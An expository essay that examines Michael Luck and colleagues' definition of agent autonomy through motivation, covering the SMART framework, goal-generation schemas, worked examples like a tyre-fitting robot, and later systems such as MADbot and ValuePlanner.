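# Michael Luck on motivation as the source of autonomy in artificial agents

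## Why does Luck define autonomy by motivation?

Computer scientists call a program or robot an agent when it acts in an environment to achieve some end, and they often call it autonomous when it does so without a person directing each step. They have never agreed on how much independence the word "autonomous" implies. Michael Luck, who has worked on artificial intelligence for more than thirty years, defends a strict definition. He holds that an agent is autonomous when it generates its own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences such as hunger, curiosity or greed. An agent that pursues only goals that others give it is not autonomous by this definition, however well it works without help.

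Luck developed his motivation-based account of autonomy with Mark d'Inverno, who wrote a doctoral thesis called "Agents, Agency and Autonomy" at University College London.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) starts from the problem that researchers used the word "agent" to mean different things. One took an agent to be a "persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". Another meant programs that do for a user what another person could do, and a third applied the word to integrated reasoning processes. Yoav Shoham, whose view of agency came closest to Luck and d'Inverno's, had remarked that "agent" meant almost nothing unless tied to a particular notion. In distributed AI, the study of systems in which several programs work on a problem together, people used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably, but Luck and d'Inverno thought the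 two terms should be kept distinct.

Eight years later, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe complained in *Autonomy* that most of the field still treated autonomy as something that emerges from flexible behaviour, so nobody could identify a process or component inside the agent as its source. They instead defined autonomy by motivation, which is a component inside the agent.

### From objects to autonomous agents

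Luck and d'Inverno wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on elementary set theory. A block of Z, called a schema, declares variables and states the conditions they must meet. Luck and d'Inverno wanted definitions that were precise and close enough to a program that people could build from them.

The building blocks are few. An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, and an action is a discrete event that changes the state of the environment. A goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, which in Z is simply a set of attributes. The 1995 version had three tiers: objects, agents and autonomous agents. By the time of Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, a fourth tier, the entity, sat underneath them. Each tier keeps the conditions of the tier below and adds one more set that must not be empty:

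- Entity: attributes ≠ { }
- Object: an entity with capabilities ≠ { }
- Agent: an object with goals ≠ { }
- Autonomous agent: an agent with motivations ≠ { }

The framework later acquired the name SMART, for Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types.

A coffee cup illustrates the first three tiers. It has attributes, such as being white and stable, and capabilities, such as holding liquid and supporting things. While it stands on a table serving nobody, it is an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it would also be an agent if someone turned it upside down and used it as a paperweight. Luck and d'Inverno took this use of "agent" from a dictionary sense that others had overlooked, "one who acts for another". In their account, the cup satisfies a goal without having one itself, and it can gain and lose the role of agent.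 They thought this mattered in practice, because a waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea has to decide whether it is still serving a customer before he clears it away.

The cup can never reach the top tier because it cannot generate a goal, but a robot might. Without power, the robot can do little more than weigh things down. With power but no goal, it can move only at random and still counts as an object. If it has the goal of riveting a panel onto a hull, it is an agent, even if the goal is only implicit in its hardware design. Suppose instead that the robot fits tyres on a production line and has three motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement concerns fixing tyres onto cars, hunger concerns maintaining power levels, and self-preservation concerns avoiding breakdowns. The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres. When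 its batteries run low, it may drop the current tyre and generate the goal of recharging, and if it has worked so long that it risks overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because it produces these goals itself in response to its situation, rather than having them imposed on it.

### Greed and the bank robbery

Luck and d'Inverno use greed to explain the difference between a motivation and a goal, on which the argument depends. Greed does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, and it would not appear in a description of the environment. But it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, if the agent's other motivations permit. Greed is a reason for the robbery, and the goal specifies what the agent must do. Luck and d'Inverno also call motivations "non-derivative" because they come from nothing further inside the agent, whereas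 goals come from motivations.

In Luck's definition, motivations produce an agent's goals and also affect how the agent satisfies them. d'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, give the example of someone who wants to cross a river. Ordinarily this person looks for a bridge or a boat, because swimming is uncomfortable. With a wild animal close behind, the person has the same goal but a different motivation, and jumps in.

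The distinction between motivation and goal is less clear for the robot than for the thief, because the robot's hunger concerns its power level, which is a describable feature of the world. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) had already distinguished goals that end once achieved, such as washing the dishes now in the sink, from "homeostatic" goals, such as always having clean dishes in the cupboard. A homeostatic goal never finishes, and it produces a new ordinary goal each time the world drifts out of bounds. The robot's hunger resembles a homeostatic goal at least as much as it resembles greed. One could reply that hunger is the standing preference and the charged battery is what satisfies it, but the 1995 definitions give no test for telling the two apart. The Z text defines goals as sets of attributes but treats motivations as a basic type with no internal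 structure.

Luck and d'Inverno adapted their definition of motivation from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who in 1990 described it as any wish, desire or preference that concerns the outcome of a reasoning task. They added that a motivation can also generate goals. They also credit Herbert Simon, who in 1979 took motivation to be whatever controls attention at a given time, and Aaron Sloman, who extended Simon's work into a computational theory of mind. Sloman, writing with Monica Croucher in 1981, argued that a mind needs a store of "springs of action". Some of these motives specify goals directly, and others generate new motives or settle conflicts between them. Luck and d'Inverno took from this the idea of two levels of attitude, one in some sense innate and the other produced by it.

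They did claim that "the role of motivation in defining autonomy" was new, though they acknowledge that Cristiano Castelfranchi had characterised autonomy through motivation a year earlier. They say the remaining difference is that they treat autonomy as absolute, meaning that an agent either has it or lacks it, whatever the context.

### The regress argument

The 1995 paper bases its main argument for defining autonomy by motivation on the definition of an agent. The argument recurs in 1998, 2003 and 2012 with little change.

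1. A thing is an agent only in so far as it serves a goal.
2. The cup, and anything like it, gets its goal from another agent. It stores coffee because a person wants coffee stored.
3. That other agent must have a goal too, or it would not be an agent. If it adopted the goal from a third agent, the same is true of the third.
4. The chain of adoption cannot run back for ever.
5. So some agents must have goals that they adopted from nobody. These agents generate their own goals, and they are the autonomous ones.
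6. What they generate their goals from is motivation.

The argument is good up to the fifth step. Someone who accepts that agents serve goals, and that most of them get those goals from other agents, has to accept that goals enter the system somewhere. But the last step does not follow, because goals that came from no other agent need not have come from a desire or preference. Covrigaru and Lindsay mention a program that produces goals at random within a preset domain. Such a program would end the regress as surely as greed does, since no other agent gave it the particular goal it lands on. They deny that producing goals this way is enough to make the program autonomous, and most people would probably agree. But the need to end the regress cannot be the reason, because the random program meets that need.

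Luck and d'Inverno have another argument that supports motivation better. In their 1998 paper, they observe that the same stimulus does not always produce the same response. If the external situation is constant, the difference must come from the agent's internal state, and they attribute it to motivation. For example, an animal may ignore food at noon and eat it at six. But internal state also includes things other than motivation, such as what the animal has learned or whether its jaw is injured. The observation gives designers a reason to include internal variables that affect an agent's behavior, and hunger is a sensible candidate, but the observation does not show that motivation in particular is the source of goals.

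The argument also doesn't establish which agents start the chain, and they need not be machines. At the end of their 1995 paper, Luck and d'Inverno class programmers as autonomous agents, who weigh time and effort against cost and ease of use and can change their own goals. An ordinary program has no motivations of its own and serves the goals that people ascribe to it. Software agents, they add, adopt their users' goals. A world with one motivated human and a million programs serving that person's goals would therefore contain no regress. The case for giving a machine motivations has to rest on what such a machine could do, for example cope with situations that its user did not foresee.

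The formal definition also has a gap, because no condition links an agent's motivations to its goals. The schema for an autonomous agent adds a set of motivations and requires only that the set not be empty. An agent with the motivation of greed and a list of goals typed in by a user would satisfy it. Elsewhere in the specification, motivations help determine what the agent perceives and which actions it selects. The specification also holds an ordinary agent's goals constant from one step to the next. It allows an autonomous agent's goals to change but does not define how. Luck and d'Inverno acknowledged that the paper did not address exactly how motivations produce goals, and they later supplied schemas for the process.

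The regress argument does not fully support Luck's definition. At most, it would show that anything that generates its own goals has motivations. The definition states the converse, that anything with motivations is autonomous, and this holds only if those motivations generate goals.

### Does autonomy come in degrees?

Covrigaru and Lindsay considered autonomy both relative and subjective, a property of how an observer describes a system. They listed ten features that make people see a system as autonomous, including selecting its own main tasks, staying viable in a varying environment, and needing no further programming once it is running. A system can have most of these features in degrees. A chess computer does badly on the list despite its skill, chiefly because it has a single top-level goal and never has to choose what to do.

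Luck and d'Inverno replied briefly in 1995 that they were defining in precise terms what is necessary for autonomy. They also complained that Covrigaru and Lindsay, who deny that a rock is autonomous, had missed that a rock can still be an agent when a camper hammers tent pegs with it. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether autonomy comes in degrees.

Luck and colleagues gave a better answer in 2003, by which time many researchers were measuring autonomy by independence. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin counted an agent as fully autonomous if it made its decisions alone, less autonomous the more agents shared in them, and command-driven if it had no say. This measure appeals to designers who want to adjust an agent's autonomy. Luck and colleagues called it the weak view, and called their own view, that autonomy is the ability to generate goals, the strong view. They argued against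 equating the two because an agent can depend heavily on others without losing any of its ability to generate goals. Suppose Michael wants to write a paper and cannot finish it without help. He depends on his co-authors, but the goal is still his. An autonomous agent may even generate the goal of deferring to an expert, or of letting a group decide on its behalf, if that serves its interests.

It seems right that independence and goal generation are different things, and that a theory that conflates them will misdescribe Michael. But it does not follow that goal generation is all-or-nothing. Luck and colleagues write that an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot, then add in parentheses that they are ignoring the possibility of degrees of goal generation. That possibility is hard to ignore, since one agent might generate nearly all of its goals and another only a few, and the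 tyre-fitting robot with three motivations has less to draw on than a person has. The formal definition draws a sharp line because it depends only on whether a set is empty. This is useful for sorting things into kinds, but it gives us no way to compare how autonomous two autonomous agents are.

Luck and his co-authors did not insist strictly on defining autonomy by motivation. They granted that independence can stand in for autonomy in practice, and that what people call autonomy matters little so long as agents have the robustness and flexibility they need. Even the 1995 paper, in its conclusion, makes a software agent's autonomy depend partly on whether it can function independently of its user, which sounds much like the weak view.

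### Whose goals are they, if a designer chose the motivations?

The harder objection is that someone has to give an agent its motivations, such as a robot's hunger. In 1998 Luck and d'Inverno cited Luc Steels, who held that traditional AI systems and most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they are not independent of their designers' control. They answered that autonomous systems exercise self-control, and must be motivated to do that. But if a designer's choice of goals deprives a machine of autonomy, it is not obvious why a designer's choice of motivations should not. d'Inverno and Luck strengthened this objection in 2012 when they wrote that an agent cannot be truly autonomous if external sources provide its goals, but said nothing comparable about external sources of motivation.

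Covrigaru and Lindsay go further than Steels. They argue that in a deterministic system, a goal can arise only from outside input or as a subgoal of an existing goal, so the system's initial structure determines, one way or another, every goal it will ever have. They conclude that autonomy should not require novelty. Someone who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema, for example, makes an autonomous decision even though both options already existed. For them, autonomy depends on the system selecting among top-level goals, "however established".

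Luck and d'Inverno could adopt much of this, and their own model was close to it. In the 1998 version, an autonomous agent retrieves its goals from a stock of known goals, later called the goal library, so generating a goal means choosing one that suits the agent's current motivations. Their main difference from Covrigaru and Lindsay is then what selects the goal.

Treating motivations as innate gives Luck and colleagues a further reply. They borrow the idea from the study of animals, which don't choose motivations such as hunger. If motivations from an outside source ruled out autonomy, dogs and people wouldn't be autonomous either, and the word would apply to nothing. Luck and colleagues hold that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent's autonomy from outside, but they openly acknowledge that designers can give it motivations that constrain and guide what it does.

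That defence works better for some motivations than for others. A designer who builds in curiosity does not decide what the agent will explore, so when the agent sets out to explore a particular part of its environment, it is reasonable to call the goal its own. But Luck and d'Inverno define the tyre-fitting robot's achievement motivation in terms of fixing tyres onto cars, which is exactly the robot's job in the factory. A robot that "generates" the goal of attaching the next tyre is hard to distinguish from one that received a standing order to attach tyres. Its claim to autonomy rests on the occasions when it stops to recharge or cool down, which it times itself according to priorities the designer set in advance.

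## How does a motivated agent generate and rank its goals?

The tyre-fitting robot can decide when to recharge only if its program can measure its hunger and weigh it against its other motivations. In 1998, Luck and d'Inverno proposed representing each motivation as a triple (m, v, b), where m is the kind of motivation, v is a real number for its strength, and b is true if the strength is fixed and false if it varies. A robot with a low battery might have the motivation (hunger, 8, false). An agent's kinds of motivation stay the same throughout its life, but their strengths can change with its circumstances. Hunger, for example, rises while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats.

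The 1998 paper doesn't specify which motivations should have a fixed strength. d'Inverno and Luck later suggested that the desire for knowledge is nearly constant, because an agent learns even while pursuing other goals. For example, someone who eats a green banana out of hunger also learns that green bananas are not sweet.

Luck and d'Inverno offer two rules for acting on motivations. An agent can act on every motivation whose strength exceeds a threshold, or only on the strongest one. Suppose the robot's hunger is at 8, its self-preservation at 7 and its achievement at 5. With a threshold of 6, the robot acts on both hunger and self-preservation, and needs a way to reconcile them if they require different actions. Under the second rule, it acts only on hunger. If every strength falls below 6, the robot has nothing to do under the threshold rule, but it still acts on its strongest motivation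 under the second. Luck and d'Inverno don't choose between the rules. They acknowledge that motivations interact in more complicated ways in animals, where one can suppress another, but they wanted a simple model that would control behaviour adequately. Designers can substitute something more elaborate.

Neither rule specifies which goal the agent should pursue. In a simple design, the designer associates each motivation with a goal. Luck and colleagues paired curiosity with avoiding obstacles in their 1998 example, but in 2003 they paired that goal with safety instead, and by 2012 they paired curiosity with exploring. The triple has no place for these associations, so they have to come from elsewhere in the design.

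### Scoring sets of goals

The formal model is more flexible than a fixed link between motivations and goals. Each autonomous agent has a goal library, its stock of known goals. The agent gives any set of goals from the library a number, the motivational effect, which measures how much gaining or dropping that set would serve its motivations. Luck and d'Inverno specify the process in three Z schemas. Below, "goals" is the agent's current set of goals, goals′ is its set afterwards, and gs and os are sets of goals from the library.

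- AssessGoals sets up the scores. It requires that library ≠ { } and goals ⊆ library, so every goal the agent has must come from its library. The function satisfygenerate(gs) gives the effect of achieving gs in addition to the current goals, and satisfydestroy(gs) gives the effect of giving gs up. Both depend on the agent's motivations and current goals.
- GenerateGoals adds the set that scores highest. It selects a gs for which satisfygenerate(gs) ≥ satisfygenerate(os) for every os ⊆ library, and then goals′ = goals ∪ gs.
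- DestroyGoals drops the set that the agent would benefit most from losing. It selects a gs for which satisfydestroy(gs) ≥ satisfydestroy(os) for every os ⊆ library, and then goals′ = goals \ gs.

Scoring sets of goals, rather than single goals, lets the agent account for how goals affect one another. Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent should not generate a goal it already has, or one that is incompatible with its existing goals. The schemas don't forbid either, so the scoring function has to discourage them. The empty set is also a candidate, so an agent can leave its goals unchanged if every change would make things worse. If two sets tie for the highest score, the schemas allow the agent to choose either one.

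The schemas specify which set of goals the agent must select but not how to find it, and checking every set would soon become impractical, since a library of only 20 goals contains 1,048,576 sets. Luck and d'Inverno specify the scoring function's inputs and require it to return a whole number, but they give no formula. In the 2012 version, d'Inverno and Luck added the agent's current perceptions to the inputs, so a robot could, for instance, score "recharge" higher when it sees a free charging point.

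### Why the robot gets stuck

Luck and d'Inverno write that an agent should select the goals that contribute most to its motivations unless it would gain more by dropping some of its current goals. To do this, the agent has to compare its best addition with its best removal. But GenerateGoals and DestroyGoals each maximise their own score, and no schema compares the two results or specifies which operation to run.

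The tyre-fitting robot example shows another problem. The papers don't specify a scoring function, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the robot has the goal "fit tyres", which is worth 5. The goal "recharge" is worth the current strength of the robot's hunger, and holding both goals reduces their total worth by 10 because they conflict. The score for each step is the change in total worth.

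| Hunger | Add "recharge" | Drop "fit tyres" | Swap "fit tyres" for "recharge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| 8 | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| 12 | +2 | −5 | +7 |

At hunger 8, adding "recharge" gains 8 and loses 10, so it scores −2. Dropping "fit tyres" scores −5. Keeping the same goals scores 0, so the robot carries on fitting tyres, even though replacing that goal with "recharge" would gain 3. The comparison that Luck and d'Inverno call for in their prose would not help, because both options it compares score below 0.

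At hunger 12, the robot swaps "fit tyres" for "recharge" in two steps. Adding "recharge" gains 2, and then dropping "fit tyres" gains another 5 because it ends the conflict. The robot would benefit from swapping as soon as its hunger passes 5, but it doesn't start until its hunger passes 10, so it never recharges if its battery runs flat at hunger 9.

Luck and d'Inverno's *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995) already describes the robot as replacing its tyre-fitting goal when power is low, but its only schema for generating goals adds them and never removes any. d'Inverno and Luck's *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework* then introduced a separate score for dropping goals, and the 1998 paper supplied the schema that uses it. None of these papers has a single operation that both adds and drops goals.

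A scoring function that counts what dropping a goal makes possible would solve this problem. Dropping "fit tyres" would then score +3 instead of −5, because the score would include the 8 that the robot could gain by recharging afterwards. The robot would drop "fit tyres" and then add "recharge". It would need another goal in the meantime, because Luck's definition requires an agent to have at least one goal, and the schemas preserve this condition at every step. A designer could avoid the difficulty with a single operation that scores complete sets of goals and moves directly to the best set.

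### Retrieving goals and discovering them

An agent only retrieves goals from its library, so the robot can work out when to recharge but cannot come up with the idea of recharging if the library doesn't contain it. d'Inverno and Luck acknowledged in a footnote to their 2012 paper that it would be interesting for an agent to discover new goals that satisfy its motivations, and suggested that it might do so by analogy. They left the matter to future work, which is a notable omission because the paper is about creativity.

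Addison (2024) takes up a related problem in *la VIDA*. When an agent operates for a long time in an uncertain environment, its goals may no longer apply, and it may have little guidance on what to pursue instead. Addison proposes a mechanism for choosing new goals that are broadly useful in the environment, draw on the agent's existing skills and respect social norms.

### Accepting and refusing other agents' goals

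An autonomous agent can also take on a goal from another agent, which Luck and d'Inverno call goal adoption. In their example, Anne wants to move a table that she cannot lift alone, so she asks Bill to help. Bill is autonomous, so he helps only if doing so serves his own motivations.

The formal rule is stricter than this suggests. Bill can adopt a requested set of goals, gs, only if no other set in his library scores higher. In symbols, there must be no hs ⊆ library for which satisfygenerate(hs) > satisfygenerate(gs). Benefiting from helping is therefore not enough. Suppose that helping Anne is worth 3 to Bill, writing a letter is worth 4, and he has time for both. The two together score 7, so the rule prevents him from adopting Anne's goal alone. If his library offers nothing else worthwhile, he can accept her goal once he has added the letter to his goals, because no other set then scores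 higher. An agent that follows this rule must adopt its own worthwhile goals before it takes on another agent's.

Bill assesses Anne's request with the same function that he uses for his own goals. In *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling*, Luck and d'Inverno (1996) treat both originating a goal and adopting someone else's as goal generation, because an agent does either only when the goal has a positive motivational effect. d'Inverno and Luck (2012) add that an agent always adopts a goal to satisfy a selfish motivation, even if people would call the goal altruistic. This follows from their definition of adoption and is not a finding about why agents help. Their agents could still be helpful, since a designer could give an agent a strong motivation to please others.

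A server agent has no motivations, so it has no basis for refusing new goals. The schema for server agents checks that the new goals differ from those the agent already serves, then adds them. Suppose Anne is using a cup as a paperweight and Bill wants to drink tea from it. He can try to use the cup without disturbing her papers, persuade her to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel.

Luck and d'Inverno call goal adoption voluntary for autonomous agents and obligatory for all others. They reserve "cooperation" for agents that can resist. A secretary cooperates with the person giving instructions because the secretary can withdraw at any point, but a computer terminal does not cooperate with its user. Even an autonomous agent can serve a goal without adopting it. If Anne incapacitated Bill and laid him against the door to keep out the draught, he would serve her goal without cooperating.

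Bill can also abandon a goal he has adopted. He might stop helping with the table if Anne interfered with something he was using, such as his own cup. Luck and d'Inverno say that dropping the goal must be the most beneficial course for him, but their schema for this case requires only that he has the goals he drops.

### What makes a goal worth pursuing

Steve Munroe, a doctoral student of Luck's at Southampton, worked on how an agent could calculate the worth of a goal. In *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals*, Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno (2003) give each motivation an intensity between 0 and 1 and a set of cues that change it. Some cues change the intensity by a fixed amount, for example when a particular person comes near. Others change it in proportion to a measurement, such as the number of books lying around an untidy room. The worth of a goal depends on the intensity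 of the motivation behind it and on the current environment, so a meal is worth much more to a very hungry agent than to one that has just eaten.

Munroe and colleagues also wanted agents to benefit from partly achieving a goal. Traditional systems treat a goal as either achieved or not, so an agent that cannot fully achieve a goal is likely to drop it and gain nothing. In their model, the agent measures how close the current state is to the goal state. It gains more when the state is closer and when the motivation is more intense, and fully achieving the goal reduces the motivation as much as possible.

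Suppose the robot's hunger has an intensity of 0.8 and the robot charges its battery to three-quarters of the level it wanted. If its gain is intensity multiplied by closeness to that level, it gains 0.6. I assumed the multiplication for this illustration, because they specify only the inputs and outputs of these functions. Their short paper refers readers to a longer one for the full definitions, but the longer one omits the definitions of worth and partial satisfaction for lack of space.

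In *Towards Motivation-Based Decisions for Worth Goals*, Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno apply the model to an agent that keeps a storeroom stocked with batteries and transistors. As stocks run down, the agent's motivation to restock grows, and its intensity determines how many of each item the agent aims to buy. Two other motivations, concerned with money and time, limit what it can buy. When the agent cannot satisfy all three, it ranks them by intensity. It satisfies the most intense as far as possible, then turns to the next without undoing what it has achieved, so it may settle for fewer parts than it wanted. This procedure gives some weight to every motivation, but a motivation that is only slightly more intense than another still takes complete priority over it.

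Munroe and colleagues argue that motivation is a broader concept than utility, the number a conventional agent uses to rank its options. They say that designers often calculate utilities in advance, whereas a motivated agent calculates them as its internal state changes. This distinguishes motivated agents from systems with fixed utilities, but a utility function can also take battery level as an input. An agent with such a function would rank recharging much as a motivated robot does.

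Munroe's thesis, *Motivation and Autonomy for Pre-Negotiation* (2005), uses both of the 1998 rules, the threshold to generate goals and the strongest motivation to rank them. The agent generates a goal when the intensity of at least one associated motivation reaches its threshold. It then ranks its goals by worth, which is determined by the most intense motivation associated with each goal. Several motivations can be associated with the same goal. For example, a person might travel abroad for enjoyment or to escape the police.

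Munroe acknowledges a drawback of ranking goals in this way. A goal that serves three motivations with intensities of 4 would rank below a goal that serves one motivation with an intensity of 6, although the three add up to 12. He ignores the problem because it makes no difference to his work on negotiation. Adding the intensities would solve it, but then a goal that serves many weak motivations could outrank an urgent one.

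Munroe's approach would also help the tyre-fitting robot, because it separates generating goals from choosing which to pursue. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* uses the same division to compare work across the field. If the robot's hunger threshold is 8 or lower, then at hunger 8 it generates the goal "recharge" even though this conflicts with "fit tyres". It can then compare the two goals, worth 8 and 5, and choose to recharge. Munroe says that agents should prefer goals of higher worth, but he leaves the details of selection to others.

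## What happened when motivated agents were built?

An agent that has chosen a goal still has to work out how to achieve it. AI researchers usually leave this to a planner, a program that takes a starting state, some goals and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goals. A traditional planner gets all its goals from a user in advance and stops once it has a plan. In *A Motivation Based Planning and Execution Framework*, Coddington and Luck (2004) objected that such a planner has no contact with the environment it plans for, and so loses information that could narrow down its plans. They designed an architecture that takes account of how the agent and its environment interact. The context of this interaction limits the goals the agent might generate, and helps it rank them and choose between plans.

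Their model gives each motivation a name, a value and an importance, as Coddington explains in *Motivations for MADbot* (2006). The value measures the motivation's current strength, as in the 1998 triple. Importance replaces the entry that recorded whether the strength was fixed, and is used to settle conflicts. If a robot needs to recharge while next to an interesting object, recharging matters more than photographing the object. An agent built on this model favours plans whose actions satisfy its motivations. But the 2004 work did not implement a way to generate goals or choose among competing ones.

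### A Mars rover with six motivations

Coddington worked on goal generation in MADbot, short for Motivated And Goal Directed Robot. Luck did not co-write the MADbot papers, but their model of motivations comes from the paper he wrote with Coddington. Coddington, Maria Fox, Jonathan Gough, Derek Long and Ivan Serina introduced the project in *MADbot* (2005), and Coddington's 2006 paper describes how it works. Her example is a Mars rover on a map of eight waypoints, and the team also used the system to control two real robots.

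The rover has six motivations. Four of them monitor a quantity and generate a goal when it crosses a threshold:

| Motivation | Quantity monitored | Threshold | Goal generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge (100 at the start) | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take a panoramic image |
| Communicate image data | Free storage space (30 at the start) | Below 10 | Send images to the lander |
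| Relocalise | Distance since the rover last fixed its position | Above 60 | Fix its position again |

A fifth motivation, safety, generates the goal of reaching a safe state when an action fails. The sixth, replan, makes the rover search for a better plan during long actions, without generating a goal.

In Coddington's example, a science team gives the rover two goals, to photograph objectives 2 and 3. The planner sends it from waypoint 1 through waypoints 2, 3 and 5 to waypoint 4, where it calibrates its camera and photographs objective 2. The first drive takes 16 units of time and each of the next five actions takes 20, so 116 units have passed since the start. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the rover generates a goal to take a panoramic image. The planner revises the rest of the plan to include it, and taking the image resets the clock to zero.

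The rover then calibrates its camera again and sets off for objective 3, driving back through waypoint 5 to waypoint 3. By the time it arrives, it has used 70 units of charge and has 30 left. This is below the threshold of 40, so the rover generates the goal of recharging.

Coddington doesn't remark on it, but her figures show that the rover had just passed a charger at waypoint 5 without recharging, because its charge was exactly 40 and the rule requires it to be below 40. It was about to miss a chance to relocalise in the same way. It had reached waypoint 3, where it can relocalise, after travelling 58 units against a limit of 60, so its next drive in any direction would generate the goal of coming back. Each threshold applies to a single number, so the rover can't recharge or relocalise slightly early when it is already in the right place.

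Coddington does discuss a more serious problem. The planner doesn't take battery charge into account, so the rover can run out of power after it generates the goal of recharging but before it reaches a charger. The planner she used, ADAPT_LPG, often made this worse by putting new goals at the end of the plan. In the example, finishing the old plan first would use 15 of the remaining 30 units and leave the rover at waypoint 8, and returning to the charger at waypoint 5 would take another 20. She suggested more cautious thresholds, or making the planner achieve the rover's own goals as early as possible, but left both for further work.

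An advantage of this design is that the rover doesn't need orders. After photographing both objectives, it keeps generating goals to take panoramic images, send them to the lander, recharge and relocalise. A real rover has limited opportunities to communicate with ground control, so this design could let it do useful work between contacts.

The rover is much simpler than Luck and d'Inverno's formal model. It has one goal for each motivation and never scores sets of goals. But it doesn't have to give up photographing objective 3 in order to recharge, because its planner can schedule one after the other. The tyre-fitting robot's conflict between its work and recharging might also disappear if it had such a planner.

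### Moving the motivations into the planner

Coddington's second design gives the planner the information it lacked. It removes the four motivations in the table as separate components and writes their thresholds into the planner's description of each action. The rover may drive from one waypoint to the next only if three conditions hold:

- charge − charge used by the drive ≥ energy threshold
- time since last panoramic image + duration of the drive ≤ image threshold
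- distance since last relocalising + length of the drive ≤ position threshold

With an energy threshold of 40, the rover could not have left waypoint 5 with 40 units of charge, because the drive to waypoint 3 would have reduced it to 30. The planner would have had to add a recharge first.

Coddington tried this design with three planners, and only one of them, SGPlan, produced a plan. The plan contained redundant actions but kept every quantity within its limits. Metric-FF reported that no plan could be found, and LPG-td ran out of time after 30 minutes. Both found plans quickly when she wrote only one or two of the motivations into the planner. SGPlan also failed when she removed the charger at waypoint 5. The rover would then have needed a bigger recharge for the problem to be solvable.

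A rover of this second kind does nothing unless someone gives it a goal. Its thresholds are conditions on actions, so they have no effect until the planner has a goal. In the planner's model, even the time since the last panoramic image increases only when the rover acts. The rover will recharge on the way to photographing a rock, but being idle for too long will never cause it to set out to take a panoramic image.

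The two designs use the same quantities and the same kind of threshold, but only the first rover is autonomous in Luck's sense. When a quantity crosses its threshold, that rover gets a new top-level goal. In the second design, the planner treats keeping the battery charged as a constraint and adds recharging only as a step towards somebody else's goal. Having to keep its battery charged is therefore not enough to make a rover autonomous by Luck's definition.

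Coddington proposed combining the designs according to how much damage each failure would do. A rover with a flat battery is stuck for good, and one that has lost track of its position can't act effectively, so the planner would handle energy and position as limits. Running out of storage only means overwriting old images, and a late panoramic image does no harm, so those two motivations would stay outside the planner and generate goals. Her tests suggest that planners could handle this, since Metric-FF and LPG-td could manage up to about two motivations, but she did not report testing the full hybrid.

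### Choosing among competing goals

MADbot's Goal Arbitration component is meant to decide which goals to pursue when the rover lacks the time or resources for all of them. Coddington left the details of how it would work to future research. She pointed to the 2004 paper, in which the values of the motivations could set the priorities of the goals they generate. The published run doesn't test this, because MADbot never has to abandon a goal and generates its two new goals at different times.

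Nick Hawes's *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* uses the example of a futuristic household robot to divide the subject into three problems: how to represent an agent's drives, how to generate goals from them, and how to select the goals to act on. MADbot has working solutions to the first two, using monitored quantities and thresholds, but its design only leaves a place for a solution to the third. The survey found far more research on how to achieve goals than on why an agent should have them or how it should choose among them.

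Luck worked on the choice of goals with Felipe Meneguzzi, then a doctoral student at King's College London. They started from the belief-desire-intention model, a common design in which an agent acts on what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. In a programming language such as AgentSpeak(L), a developer gives such an agent a fixed library of plans, which are triggered by events in the environment. *Extending agent languages for autonomy* (Meneguzzi, 2008) describes how he and Luck added a layer of reasoning above the agent's ordinary plans and a language for describing motivations. With this layer, the agent can consider a goal before committing to it and a course of action before carrying out a plan. Its motivations can also generate goals, so it no longer has to wait for an event.

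Meneguzzi also let the agent state its goals as desired conditions of the world and combine existing plans into new ones to reach them. This matters for motivated agents because they may generate goals that no existing plan achieves. The agent can save the new plans in its library to work faster next time. Meneguzzi says that he and Luck demonstrated the motivation layer's effectiveness in experiments, but his summary gives no figures. He also added social norms to the language to prevent unwelcome behaviour by autonomous agents.

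Addison based la VIDA on the household robot from Hawes's survey and imagined it stranded on an island with no floors to vacuum. The robot's roles determine its drives, so a housekeeper has a drive to maintain order. Each goal in its library has a utility from 0 to 20 and an urgency from 0 to 5. Urgency grows while the robot neglects the goal and returns to zero when it selects the goal. The robot looks for goals that have high utility and suit its personality, values and needs.

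In the journal version, Addison compared the system with and without its motivations and found that the motivated version achieved goals of higher average utility. This is encouraging, but Addison generated the numbers attached to the island goals at random and then kept them fixed, so the result doesn't show that the robot would choose well on a real island. The library also contained the island goals from the beginning, so the robot did not have to create them.

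### Motivated agents with language models

Language models can generate goals that nobody has listed in advance. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one in ValuePlanner, an agent that lives in a simulated home and has no assigned task. They gave it seven values adapted from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values. These include achievement, hedonism, bodily security and stewardship (looking after the home). Each persona has its own weights for the seven values.

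The language model proposes a series of goals that should satisfy the persona's values, given its current energy and hunger. The model also acts as a critic, looking for mistakes and better alternatives. A conventional planner then works out the actions, and if it finds no plan, the model has to revise the goal. This is close to MADbot's first design, in which motivations outside the planner supplied its goals.

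The agent aims to maximise the total of each step's contribution to the seven values, multiplied by their weights:

total value = Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

Here w is the list of weights and ΔVₜ lists the gains from step t. If cleaning a room improves stewardship by 5, it contributes 4 for a persona that gives stewardship a weight of 0.8, and 1 for a persona with a weight of 0.2. Cleaning can also count towards the security of the home, and the formula adds the two contributions. Munroe's ranking would have counted only the more intense motivation.

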